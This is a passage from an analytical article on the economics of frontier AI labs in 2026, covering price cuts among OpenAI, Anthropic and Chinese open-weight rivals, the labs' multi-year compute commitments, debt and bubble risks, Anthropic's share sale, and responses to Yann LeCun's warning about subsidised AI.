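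| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol | from $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, a larger model than Sol | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| November | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra replace Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the top models | from $10 / $50 to $8 / $40 |

Sonnet 5 is the closest thing to a test of a price rise. Anthropic announced in advance that the model's price would go up, which gave customers time to adjust, but then decided against the increase. Anthropic evidently didn't want to risk losing customers, though its decision doesn't show that they would have left.

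Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8 but came close to the performance of Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, at half the price. Anthropic released it just six weeks after Fable 5, which made Fable 5's higher price hard to justify even within Anthropic's own lineup. The Decoder described Opus 5 as a response to pricing pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

The list prices don't show that rereading cached text has also become cheaper. Woolf says these cache reads make up 96 to 99% of coding agents' "token expenditure". Their price was 75% lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, so Woolf concludes that the newer model cost 70 to 75% less to use. That estimate of the saving is probably too high, because cached tokens cost far less than output tokens and therefore make up a smaller share of the bill than of the token count.

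Opus 5.5's pricing suggests a lower figure. Anthropic cut its cache price by 60% and its other prices by 20%, and said the model cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. If the number of tokens stayed the same, those figures fit a bill that is about half cache reads. On such a bill, Fable 5.1's cache discount would have saved a bit under 40%, still a large cut for a model whose main list prices had not changed.

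Subscriptions got cheaper in a similarly indirect way. In July, OpenAI left its monthly prices and quotas unchanged but made Luna and its mid-range model, Terra, use fewer credits. Subscribers could do more work for the same fee, the opposite of what happens when a lab tightens its limits.

The two labs did manage to charge more by releasing a better model priced above the old one, as they had in the spring. In December their best models each cost $8 and $40, 60% more than Opus 4.8 had cost in early June. But they couldn't keep the whole increase, and a customer content with Fable 5.1's performance could get roughly the same from Opus 5.5 for $4 and $20.

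### Why OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%

OpenAI said the July cuts passed on savings from greater efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, reducing serving costs by 20%, and that its experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if the two gains compound, they reduce the cost by about 30%, far less than 80%.

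The rest could have come from other improvements OpenAI mentioned, such as better routing of requests, or from its profit margin. If Luna's serving cost fell by 30% and its price by 80%, OpenAI still covered that cost only if Luna's gross margin was at least 71% before the cut. That is possible for a small model, since Rolfes estimated a margin of about 70% for the much larger Opus 4.8. But Rolfes calls the price war "subsidized, not won".

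Competition explains the size of the cut better than efficiency does. OpenAI published a chart comparing Luna with other models on quality and cost per task. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Efficiency may have made the cut affordable, but a lab with no competitors could have kept the savings.

### Pressure from Chinese open-weight models

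Rising AI bills helped DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, attract users from Silicon Valley to Europe, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

Open-weight models limit what a frontier lab can charge. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for 10 cents, and a better closed model saves two minutes of checking by an employee paid $60 an hour. That time is worth $2, so the closed model is worth up to $2.10 per job. But if a company is sorting a million customer emails without checking the results, and both models are good enough, the closed model is worth no more than the open-weight model's price.

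The labs' price cuts fit this pattern. From late June to late September, OpenAI cut the output price of its Luna line by 92%, from $6 to $0.50, and that of its Sol line by 67%, from $30 to $10. The price of the best models fell by only 20%, and not until November. Luna had the closest substitutes. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released in April, cost $0.28 for output, so the cuts took Luna from 21 times that price to less than twice it.

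Rolfes argued in June that open-weight models threaten Anthropic less than their benchmark scores suggest. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their compliance procedures and their systems for testing and releasing software, and a new model alone does not replace that work. Woolf thinks switching is easy, because many coding tools let a programmer change models with a single setting. Both are probably right about different customers. A bank that has spent months approving one supplier will tolerate a higher price for longer than a start-up will.

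Anthropic's pricing suggests it did not feel very secure. It kept Fable's input and output prices at $10 and $50 for about five months, which is some evidence of pricing power. But on the same day that OpenAI halved the price of Sol, Anthropic priced Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work, 20% below its predecessor.

### Whether a price war pays

A lab can profit from cutting prices even if it and its rival would both earn more if neither did. Suppose two labs each take $100 from customers with fixed AI budgets and spend $40 on serving them, leaving each a gross profit of $60. One cuts its prices by 20% and attracts $30 of the other's business. Each dollar of its revenue now costs 50 cents to serve, so its gross profit rises to $65, while the other lab's falls to $42. If the other lab matches the cut and wins its customers back, each makes $50.

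Each lab does better by cutting prices, whatever the other does, but when both do, they end up worse off than they started. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending platform Ramp, similarly said in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war was reducing both labs' ability to profit from AI. He also thought investors were wrong to assume that more capable models would command ever higher prices, because technology doesn't normally reach the market that way.

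The example assumes fixed budgets, but total spending on AI was growing fast. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing. Data from Vercel, which gives developers access to many models through one service, support her. Woolf reports that the cost of a token on Vercel fell to 43.3% of its April level while total spending rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Improvements in the models may explain part of that increase, and Woolf thinks they were the main reason.

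The evidence from the labs' revenue is less consistent. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by almost 50% in the third quarter, despite the price cuts. But OpenAI's run rate stayed flat for two months after it halved Sol's price in September. Customers may have done the same work for less money, though the poor reception of GPT-6.2 could also explain this.

More revenue doesn't guarantee more profit either. If a lab halves its prices and its customers double their use, its revenue stays the same, but its profit falls unless the cost of serving each token also halves. Investors then cover the difference. A price war can therefore make LeCun's claim about who pays for AI more accurate, even while customers get a better deal and the labs grow.

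### Charging more for speed, and charging free users

The labs have found it easier to charge some customers more than to raise prices for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a faster version of Fable 5.2 at $16 and $80, double the normal price for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists discounts of 30 to 40% on some models for customers who can wait hours for an answer. It also includes an "Ultrafast" option at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

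The scheduled doubling is a clear price rise, but it applies only to customers who want faster answers. If 10% of a lab's use moved to a service at twice the normal price, the lab's revenue would rise by 10%. Its profit would rise by less than the extra revenue, because a chip usually serves fewer users at once when it answers faster.

Free users are the other source of money, especially for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* reports that tests of advertising in ChatGPT were already contributing to the company's growth in the first quarter. Advertising might soon cover the cost of serving free users, but advertising revenue would have to grow about 19-fold, from $2.70 to about $52 a year per free user, to eliminate OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss.

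Free users bring in more money when they subscribe, but few do. In June, Where's Your Ed At reported that OpenAI was struggling to turn free users into paying ones. At $10 a month each, the 22 million subscribers OpenAI added in the third quarter would bring in $2.6 billion a year, nearly as much as all its advertising. But the number of free users also grew, so the share of users who pay stayed at about 8%.

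Raising the price of those subscriptions would be risky while competitors are cutting theirs. Google had just lowered the price of one of its AI subscriptions when Tech Brew published *How low can tokens go?* in June. Google can also put AI into products that billions of people already use. A ChatGPT subscriber who objects to a higher price could use a cheaper or free AI product instead.

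## Spending commitments and how a bubble could burst

If the bubble LeCun warned about burst because a lab ran out of money, the lab's investors would lose first. The damage could spread because cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, are borrowing to build data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, had signed for $70.9 billion.

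### From a lab's losses to a wider fall

| Step | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lab signs contracts for computing capacity, years ahead | Nobody yet, but the lab owes the money even if its customers leave |
| 2 | Cloud companies borrow and build to fulfil the contracts | Nobody yet, but their shareholders and lenders now depend on the lab |
| 3 | The lab's revenue falls short, or investors stop covering its losses | The lab's shareholders |
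| 4 | The lab cancels or renegotiates its contracts | Cloud companies and landlords, who must find other tenants |
| 5 | Cloud companies order fewer chips, and the weaker ones miss loan payments | Chipmakers, builders, lenders and anyone who owns their shares |

The loss at the fourth step depends on whether anyone else wants the capacity. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for a lab that pays $12 billion a year. Running it costs $2 billion and the loan payments are $8 billion, which leaves $2 billion for shareholders. If the lab leaves and the next tenant pays only $9 billion, the company is $1 billion short on its loan payments. Amazon could cover that from its other businesses, but a company that only rents out AI data centres might default.

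Share prices can fall long before a lab misses a payment, because investors try to anticipate what will happen next. On 4 December 2026, news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing helped push Nvidia's shares down 7.8% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down 2.4%, according to 卓 and 陈 (2026), in *钱”途未卜？*. Shares in other chipmakers, energy companies and data-centre contractors also fell, even though OpenAI had not cancelled anything. The OpenAI news explains only part of the fall, because investors were also reacting to a hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive.

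### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $895.4 billion of spending commitments at the end of September. An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

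Anthropic's firmest spending commitments are minimum payments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, over roughly seven to ten years. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaks it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

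AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Anthropic can also end some of its data-centre leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits. Even a non-cancellable contract is worth only what the customer can pay. A cloud company whose biggest customer is near bankruptcy will probably accept lower payments rather than lose the customer.

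Anthropic has also enlarged its deal with SpaceX, originally worth about $44 billion. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing deals with SpaceX at more than $100 billion. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to leave its competitor's data centres soon.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers were contractually bound to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earned in the second quarter alone. Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap between its commitments and theirs.

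The contracts also make it harder for the hypothetical Lab B to become profitable by cutting research. Anthropic can stop a training run at any time, but it still has to pay for the chips it reserved. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases from Broadcom, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

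Still, Anthropic could survive a long stall in revenue growth. At its third-quarter pace, it brings in about $68 billion a year and spends roughly $18 billion in cash on everything except compute, leaving $50 billion for compute. It owes $21 billion more than that in the first year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, $67 billion more than its revenue would cover. Its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, plus the $81 billion it raised in November, would cover the gap until the summer of 2030. If its revenue halved immediately, the money would last until about the spring of 2029.

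These rough dates assume that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments, borrows nothing and renegotiates nothing. To pay the later bills while still spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic's purchase commitments and the leases it had signed but not yet started rose from about $105 billion at the end of that month to about $765 billion nine months later. Revenue also grew very fast, but only 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. Either Anthropic's low-growth scenario has become much more optimistic or the company is taking more risk than before.

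### OpenAI's larger commitments

OpenAI has committed to spend more than Anthropic, though it has less revenue. Its contracts include about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. AIStockWire checked suppliers' filings and company announcements and found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could leave any of them cheaply.

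*Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts spending about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's revenue run rate of $50 billion. At that rate, even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on compute, it would need investors to cover the other two thirds.

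Those investors have become harder to persuade. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI had expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. But it is seeking the money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, so investors are arguing over the terms rather than abandoning the company.

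Oracle would probably suffer most if OpenAI couldn't pay. On 20 November, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract, and called any reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong". It had just raised $20 billion by selling bonds and shares, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle does not expect to have cash left over after capital spending until at least December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year starts.

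Oracle was talking about whether it can finish the data centres. Its investors also have to worry about whether OpenAI will pay for them, which Oracle can't ensure by raising more money.

### Debt and the Bank of England's warning

Cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but they now also borrow heavily. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors in early 2026 they planned about $500 billion of combined capital spending that year. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings.

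The Bank estimates that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total over $4 trillion. This is much more than they have borrowed, because it includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. Most of it would cause no trouble if AI revenue arrived on time, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to another.

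Anthropic's chip financing shows how complex these commitments can be. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for a separate company to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The debt would include $31 billion of senior notes, which the company would repay first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Broadcom, which helped design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

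If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worth only $20 billion, the lenders would be $15.5 billion short. The junior noteholders would lose their entire $4.5 billion, and if the guarantee covered the rest, Broadcom would have to pay $11 billion. A failed AI lab would then have caused a large loss at a chipmaker that had neither lent to it nor leased to it, and an investor who read only Anthropic's balance sheet might not anticipate that loss.

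"Circular" deals are those in which suppliers fund their own customers. For example, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic has now promised Amazon at least $110 billion. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, warn that if cheaper open-weight models took the labs' customers, cloud companies would lose from both lower demand for their data centres and the falling value of their stakes in the labs. The risk is real, but Anthropic does not depend on circular funding to show demand, since its customers paid it twice as much in the third quarter as Amazon invested through those notes in three years.

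The Bank judged that the British financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict a crash. Earlier in the month, its governor, Andrew Bailey, had come closer to LeCun's argument. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) lists delayed profits among the risks he identified. Profits could be delayed even if AI eventually earned everything its supporters expect.

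### Falling share prices, a failed lab and a credit crisis

LeCun's "explosion" could mean any of three events, which need not happen together. The mildest is a fall in share prices. In the week before the Bank's report, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value, then recovered part of it. The Bank found little effect on other markets. The labs kept operating, and borrowers kept repaying their debts.

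The failure of one lab would do serious harm to fewer people than a general collapse in demand for AI. If OpenAI failed, its investors could lose all the money they put in, and Oracle and Microsoft would lose an enormous customer. But ChatGPT's users could switch to a competitor fairly easily. The competitor would need capacity to serve them and might rent some of the data centres OpenAI left, so suppliers would lose much less than if demand had collapsed everywhere.

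In a credit crisis, lenders lose so much that they stop lending to sound businesses as well. One failed lab would not cause that, because most of the largest cloud companies can repay their debts from other income. Google, for example, can cover much of its AI spending from advertising. Specialist data-centre companies are less secure. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. Investors demand a yield that high only when they see a serious chance of not being repaid.

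A fall in AI share prices could also affect debt markets. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors who had lost money on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Those sales would raise borrowing costs even for people with no stake in AI. *The AI bubble, the bills, and the bans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Man Group, a large hedge fund, warned about the boom in AI bonds in the same week as LeCun's interview, and that one of its managers saw "significant overreach" in the sector.

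### How much revenue the spending needs

Several analysts have estimated how much revenue AI must generate to justify what companies are spending on it. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the largest cloud companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years, an average of $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. They also cite Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who compared several estimates that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year of added AI revenue by 2030, about five to six times what they make now.

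A calculation of this kind spreads the investment over the years in which the equipment is useful, adds the return that investors require, and asks how much revenue would pay for both. In simplified form:

> revenue needed per year = yearly cost of the investment ÷ share of revenue left after running costs and tax

The yearly cost works like a mortgage payment, which covers both the original loan and the interest. The discount rate plays the part of the interest rate, and the useful life of the chips plays the part of the mortgage's length. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and keeps half of its AI revenue after paying for electricity, staff and tax. This is how much it needs to earn each year:

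| Useful life of the chips | 8% discount rate | 15% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $43bn | $53bn |
| Three years | $78bn | $88bn |

Halving the life of the chips raises the revenue needed by 66 to 79%, while raising the discount rate from 8% to 15% adds only 13 to 22%. For a building that lasts 20 years, the same change in the discount rate adds 57%. An analyst who thinks chips wear out or become obsolete in three years can therefore reach a much higher estimate of the revenue needed than one who assumes six, even if they agree about everything else.

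Bernstein and Cummings call their work speculative and say it relies on judgement calls about discount rates, depreciation schedules (how quickly the equipment loses value), taxes and the path of revenue. Anthropic's five-year chip leases suggest that the companies financing them expect the chips to stay useful for at least about that long.

The timing of revenue matters because chips lose value even when they sit unused. In the example, chips that last six years need to earn $43 billion a year for an 8% return. If they earn half that in each of the first two years, they need to earn $57 billion in each of the remaining four for the same return.

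AI revenue would have to rise by 50 to 57% a year to grow five- to sixfold in four years. The estimates also imply that companies already earn around $500 billion a year from AI, far more than the roughly $118 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in at their latest pace. The larger figure presumably includes what cloud companies earn from renting out capacity and from their own AI products. Some of it may be counted twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Google.

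The analysts' agreement is some evidence that their arithmetic is right, but they probably start from similar spending plans, so they could all be making the same mistake. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profits eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline". He and LeCun both think the money will come too slowly for the people paying now.

Bernstein and Cummings also compare the labs with earlier companies that lost money for years. In 2025 OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, more than twice Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. They put Anthropic's loss at $1.76, but that figure is already out of date. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about three cents per dollar of revenue.

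### Reasons to expect the revenue

AI revenue has beaten most forecasts so far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two labs passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better than superforecasters but were still too cautious.

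Anyone who rejected the labs' plans in early 2025 because such growth seemed absurd would have been badly wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the intuition that AI revenue can't grow fivefold by 2030.

But Todd also found that company leaders, who sign the compute contracts, were slightly too optimistic. A lab can earn far more than superforecasters expected and still fall short of the plan it based its spending on, as OpenAI did in November. Revenue forecasts also leave out costs, so a lab can beat them by selling more at a loss.

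The shortage of computing capacity is the other main reason for optimism. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve, and that it had underestimated its needs. Its expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter were an exception, since it normally books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If a lab gave up a data centre during such a shortage, a competitor would probably take it, and the loss at the fourth step of the chain would be small.

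Today's shortage of computing capacity is weaker evidence of demand in 2028, when much of the new capacity will have opened. Investors' money also causes part of the shortage, because OpenAI uses chips for research that its customers' payments do not cover, leaving fewer for everyone else. If investors stopped funding that research, demand would fall just as more data centres opened. The shortage is good evidence that people want AI, but not that they will pay enough for all the capacity now under construction.

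### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the same week that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A week earlier it had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, so demand was strong enough to sell more shares at a higher price.

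Anthropic's shares closed their first day up 17%, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Terrats (2026) wrote in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that they fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, Forlini reported, or around $120. Swings this large in two weeks suggest that investors have little idea what the company is worth.

The sale is evidence against one part of LeCun's warning. He doubted that investors would keep funding the labs for very long, but five months later they gave Anthropic more than it owes for compute over the following year. The money also makes a credit crisis a little less likely, because Anthropic never has to repay its shareholders, and their $81 billion can absorb losses that would otherwise reach its suppliers and their lenders.

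The sale doesn't show that Anthropic can pay for its commitments out of revenue. Investors who buy new shares are funding the company, which is what LeCun was complaining about. The shares sold were also only about 5% of the company, and the $1.75 trillion valuation comes from applying their price to the other 95%. Those shares would almost certainly sell for less if many of the existing owners tried to sell at once.

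Investors seem to distinguish between the labs. Anthropic's shares were still well above their offer price on the day Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because of doubts about OpenAI. If OpenAI's customers are moving to Anthropic, Anthropic's shareholders may gain from OpenAI's trouble. Oracle, which has built its plans around OpenAI, has much less to gain.

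## How the industry and analysts responded

Few people responded directly to LeCun's warning, and most of the direct responses came from the journalists who wrote up the interview. SpaceX and xAI did not comment to CNBC, and the outlets that reported the interview carried no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. Journalists quoted many financial analysts on AI spending that month, but they had asked about falling share prices, and the analysts did not mention LeCun.

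The labs may have stayed silent for legal reasons, not because they agreed with LeCun. American securities law limits what a company can say in public around a share sale. SpaceX had just gone public, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to. Anthropic could have replied that it was about to finish its first profitable quarter, but even that true statement might have caused it legal trouble.

### The quarrel with Musk

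eWeek and The Next Web quoted an old reply from Musk rather than a new one. In it, he said LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time". The two men have argued in public for years, mostly because LeCun rejects Musk's politics, according to The Decoder. Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’* reports that LeCun criticised how Musk ran his company in 2024, and that Musk more or less asked who LeCun was.

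This history affected how the warning came across. eWeek opened with "Old feud, fresh insult", and Gizmodo wrote in its headline that LeCun had reignited the feud. His claim about the whole industry's finances came further down, where readers could easily take it for part of the quarrel. LeCun also praised some of Musk's work. He told CNBC that SpaceX had done very well, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, and that he owns a Tesla. He called its Full Self-Driving software useful, though not really full self-driving.

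Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was harsher about xAI. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported on 24 June, he called it "a complete train wreck" and said Musk had described it that way himself. Hoffman was not replying to LeCun. He is also not a neutral judge, since he has sat for a decade on the board of Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI.

The Next Web reported that Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for capacity in xAI's data centres. Adding Anthropic's rent at the full price brings the total to about $26 billion a year. None of this bears on LeCun's wider warning, because a lab can fail through bad management even in a profitable industry.

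### OpenAI, its customers and Bezos at VivaTech

In the week of the conference, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI told Nolan that customers kept asking whether their agents were worth the money. He was not answering LeCun, but his remark was the closest thing to a response from OpenAI.

Sottiaux had no reason to exaggerate his customers' doubts, so his remark is good evidence for LeCun's view that many users won't pay much more. OpenAI was responding partly with more efficient models. These help cut costs, which is LeCun's second remedy, but they can also reduce a lab's revenue. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a task that takes a million tokens, spends $4 running it and keeps $6. If a new model does the task with half the tokens, at the same price and cost per token, the lab charges $5, spends $2 and keeps $3. Customers would have to run twice as many tasks for the lab to earn the same gross profit.

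Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the French industrial group Schneider Electric, told Nolan that he backed only AI projects with a defined business case and a way to expand. A company with this policy may pay a high price for AI in a few uses and not buy it for others.

Nolan contrasted LeCun's warning with Jeff Bezos's prediction of a labour shortage, but both could be right, because AI could make workers scarce while the labs that build it lose money. Bezos's investment firm also helped lead the funding round for LeCun's company, so Bezos's optimism about AI evidently doesn't depend on the labs LeCun criticised.

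### Agreement that the losses are a problem

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI boom, made the best case that month for LeCun's view of the labs' finances. A week after the interview, he argued in the Financial Times that the labs were all building "more or less the same product", and that this had led to price wars, high operating costs and low or even negative margins. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) quotes him comparing the business to airlines, which also buy expensive hardware from outside suppliers and compete until little profit remains.

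The comparison works because both businesses have high fixed costs. Suppose a flight with 200 seats costs $20,000 to operate, so the airline needs an average fare of $100 on a full plane. An extra passenger adds perhaps $10 to the cost, so the airline gains by selling an empty seat for $40. Its competitors have the same incentive, and if they all do this often enough, the average fare drops below $100 and they all lose money. A lab that has reserved chips for years ahead faces the same temptation, because it pays for the chips even when they are idle.

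LeCun listed higher prices as one way out, and Marcus added a reason why no lab could raise them alone. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of Luna five weeks later fits Marcus's account well.

The labs' third-quarter accounts fit the airline comparison less well. Anthropic's margin was much better than OpenAI's, which selling similar products can't explain, and no airline could match Anthropic's revenue growth.

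In his headline, Ma applies the comparison to "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, but the Marcus passage he quotes is about language models. Amazon and Google are in a better position than the labs because they can rent their data centres to whichever lab wins. Optimists point out that railways stayed useful after the railway bubble burst. Marcus replied that most chips lose value as better ones come out, and that more efficient systems might not need as many.

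Philip Straehl, chief investment officer at Morningstar Wealth, also expected prices to fall, but because computing capacity was growing too rapidly. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) quotes his report from the week before. He expected this overbuilding to hurt companies' returns and eventually reduce investment, with chipmakers especially exposed.

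A glut like that would help a lab that rents its chips for short periods, because its serving costs would fall. The lab would get the cost cuts LeCun called for at the cloud companies' expense. A lab with long contracts would be worse off, because it would keep paying the old price for its chips while competitors paid less.

### The losses as an investment

Gizmodo thought LeCun was probably right, but it cited Uber as a precedent against him. Uber spent investors' money to undercut its competitors, then raised its prices once they had gone. It did not report an annual operating profit until 2023, 14 years after its founding. This precedent is evidence against LeCun's view that investors can't keep paying for most people's use of AI for very long, but not against his claim that they pay for it now.

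Uber's approach depended on competitors leaving the market, which is harder to bring about in AI because anyone can keep running an open-weight model after its developer fails. A lab that outlasted every competitor would still have to compete with the last models they released, at least until those became outdated.

Gizmodo also noted that Uber grew when interest rates were near zero. But it argued that AI companies could still raise almost unlimited money, and cited SpaceX's rising share price as a sign of how irrational investors had become. By 23 June, SpaceX's shares had fallen 22% in five days, according to CleanTechnica.

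Several financial analysts were optimistic about AI that month, though they were not responding to LeCun. David Kelly, chief strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, expected the AI boom to lift share prices through the second half of the year, according to The Next Web's *The AI bubble didn’t pop. It sent the bill*. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told clients that demand from businesses in Asia was "showing no cracks in the armor".

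LeCun had not disputed the demand or the share prices. In Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026), David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors distinguished the companies "receiving the checks" from those "writing the checks". Chipmakers get paid whether or not a lab makes money. A rise in Nvidia's share price therefore shows that labs and cloud companies are spending heavily, which is what worries LeCun.

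The optimists' best evidence was Polen Capital, a Florida investment firm whose assets fell from about $14 billion to under $2 billion after it passed over Nvidia in favour of the software company Adobe. An investor who correctly predicts that a boom will end can still be ruined by acting too early. LeCun gave no date, so his warning doesn't help investors decide when to act.

The Next Web argued that the boom and the bubble had become the same story, citing a single week in June when companies were borrowing record amounts to build AI while customers were moving from flat subscriptions to usage-based billing. The article doesn't name LeCun, but if customers accept the new billing, the subsidies he described could end gradually through higher bills rather than in a bubble explosion.

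The article's evidence about debt is weaker. It noted that NextEra Energy, an American power company, had become the world's largest issuer of hybrid bonds, which combine features of debt and shares. The article cited this as a sign that the industry could not fund its expansion from its own income. But power companies have long borrowed to build, and NextEra raised some of the money to take over another power company, Dominion Energy.

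The article identified a danger that LeCun left out, which is that a government order can stop a lab from selling its best product overnight, however sound its prices and costs are. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone. A contract that tracked Anthropic's unlisted shares fell about 3.7%.

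### LeCun's motives and record

The Next Web objected that LeCun is selling an alternative. That objection applies to his judgement of how patient investors will be, but not to his claim about losses. The Decoder agreed that his comments were not entirely selfless, but noted that if the bubble burst, investment could fall across the whole market instead of moving to his research.

Another objection, which Musk's old remark summarizes, is that LeCun has underestimated language models before. The best-known example is from January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

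This record is a good reason to doubt LeCun's claim that reliable agents need world models. It also slightly weakens his claim that the best systems cost more than users will pay, because a model that can do more than he expects may be worth more to customers. But it doesn't affect his claim about losses, because OpenAI's losses kept growing during 2026 while its models improved.

TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* was more sympathetic. It took LeCun's comments as a sign of growing unease among insiders, though it noted that demand was still strong. It named no other insiders, and LeCun no longer worked at a large AI developer.

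### The fall in technology shares

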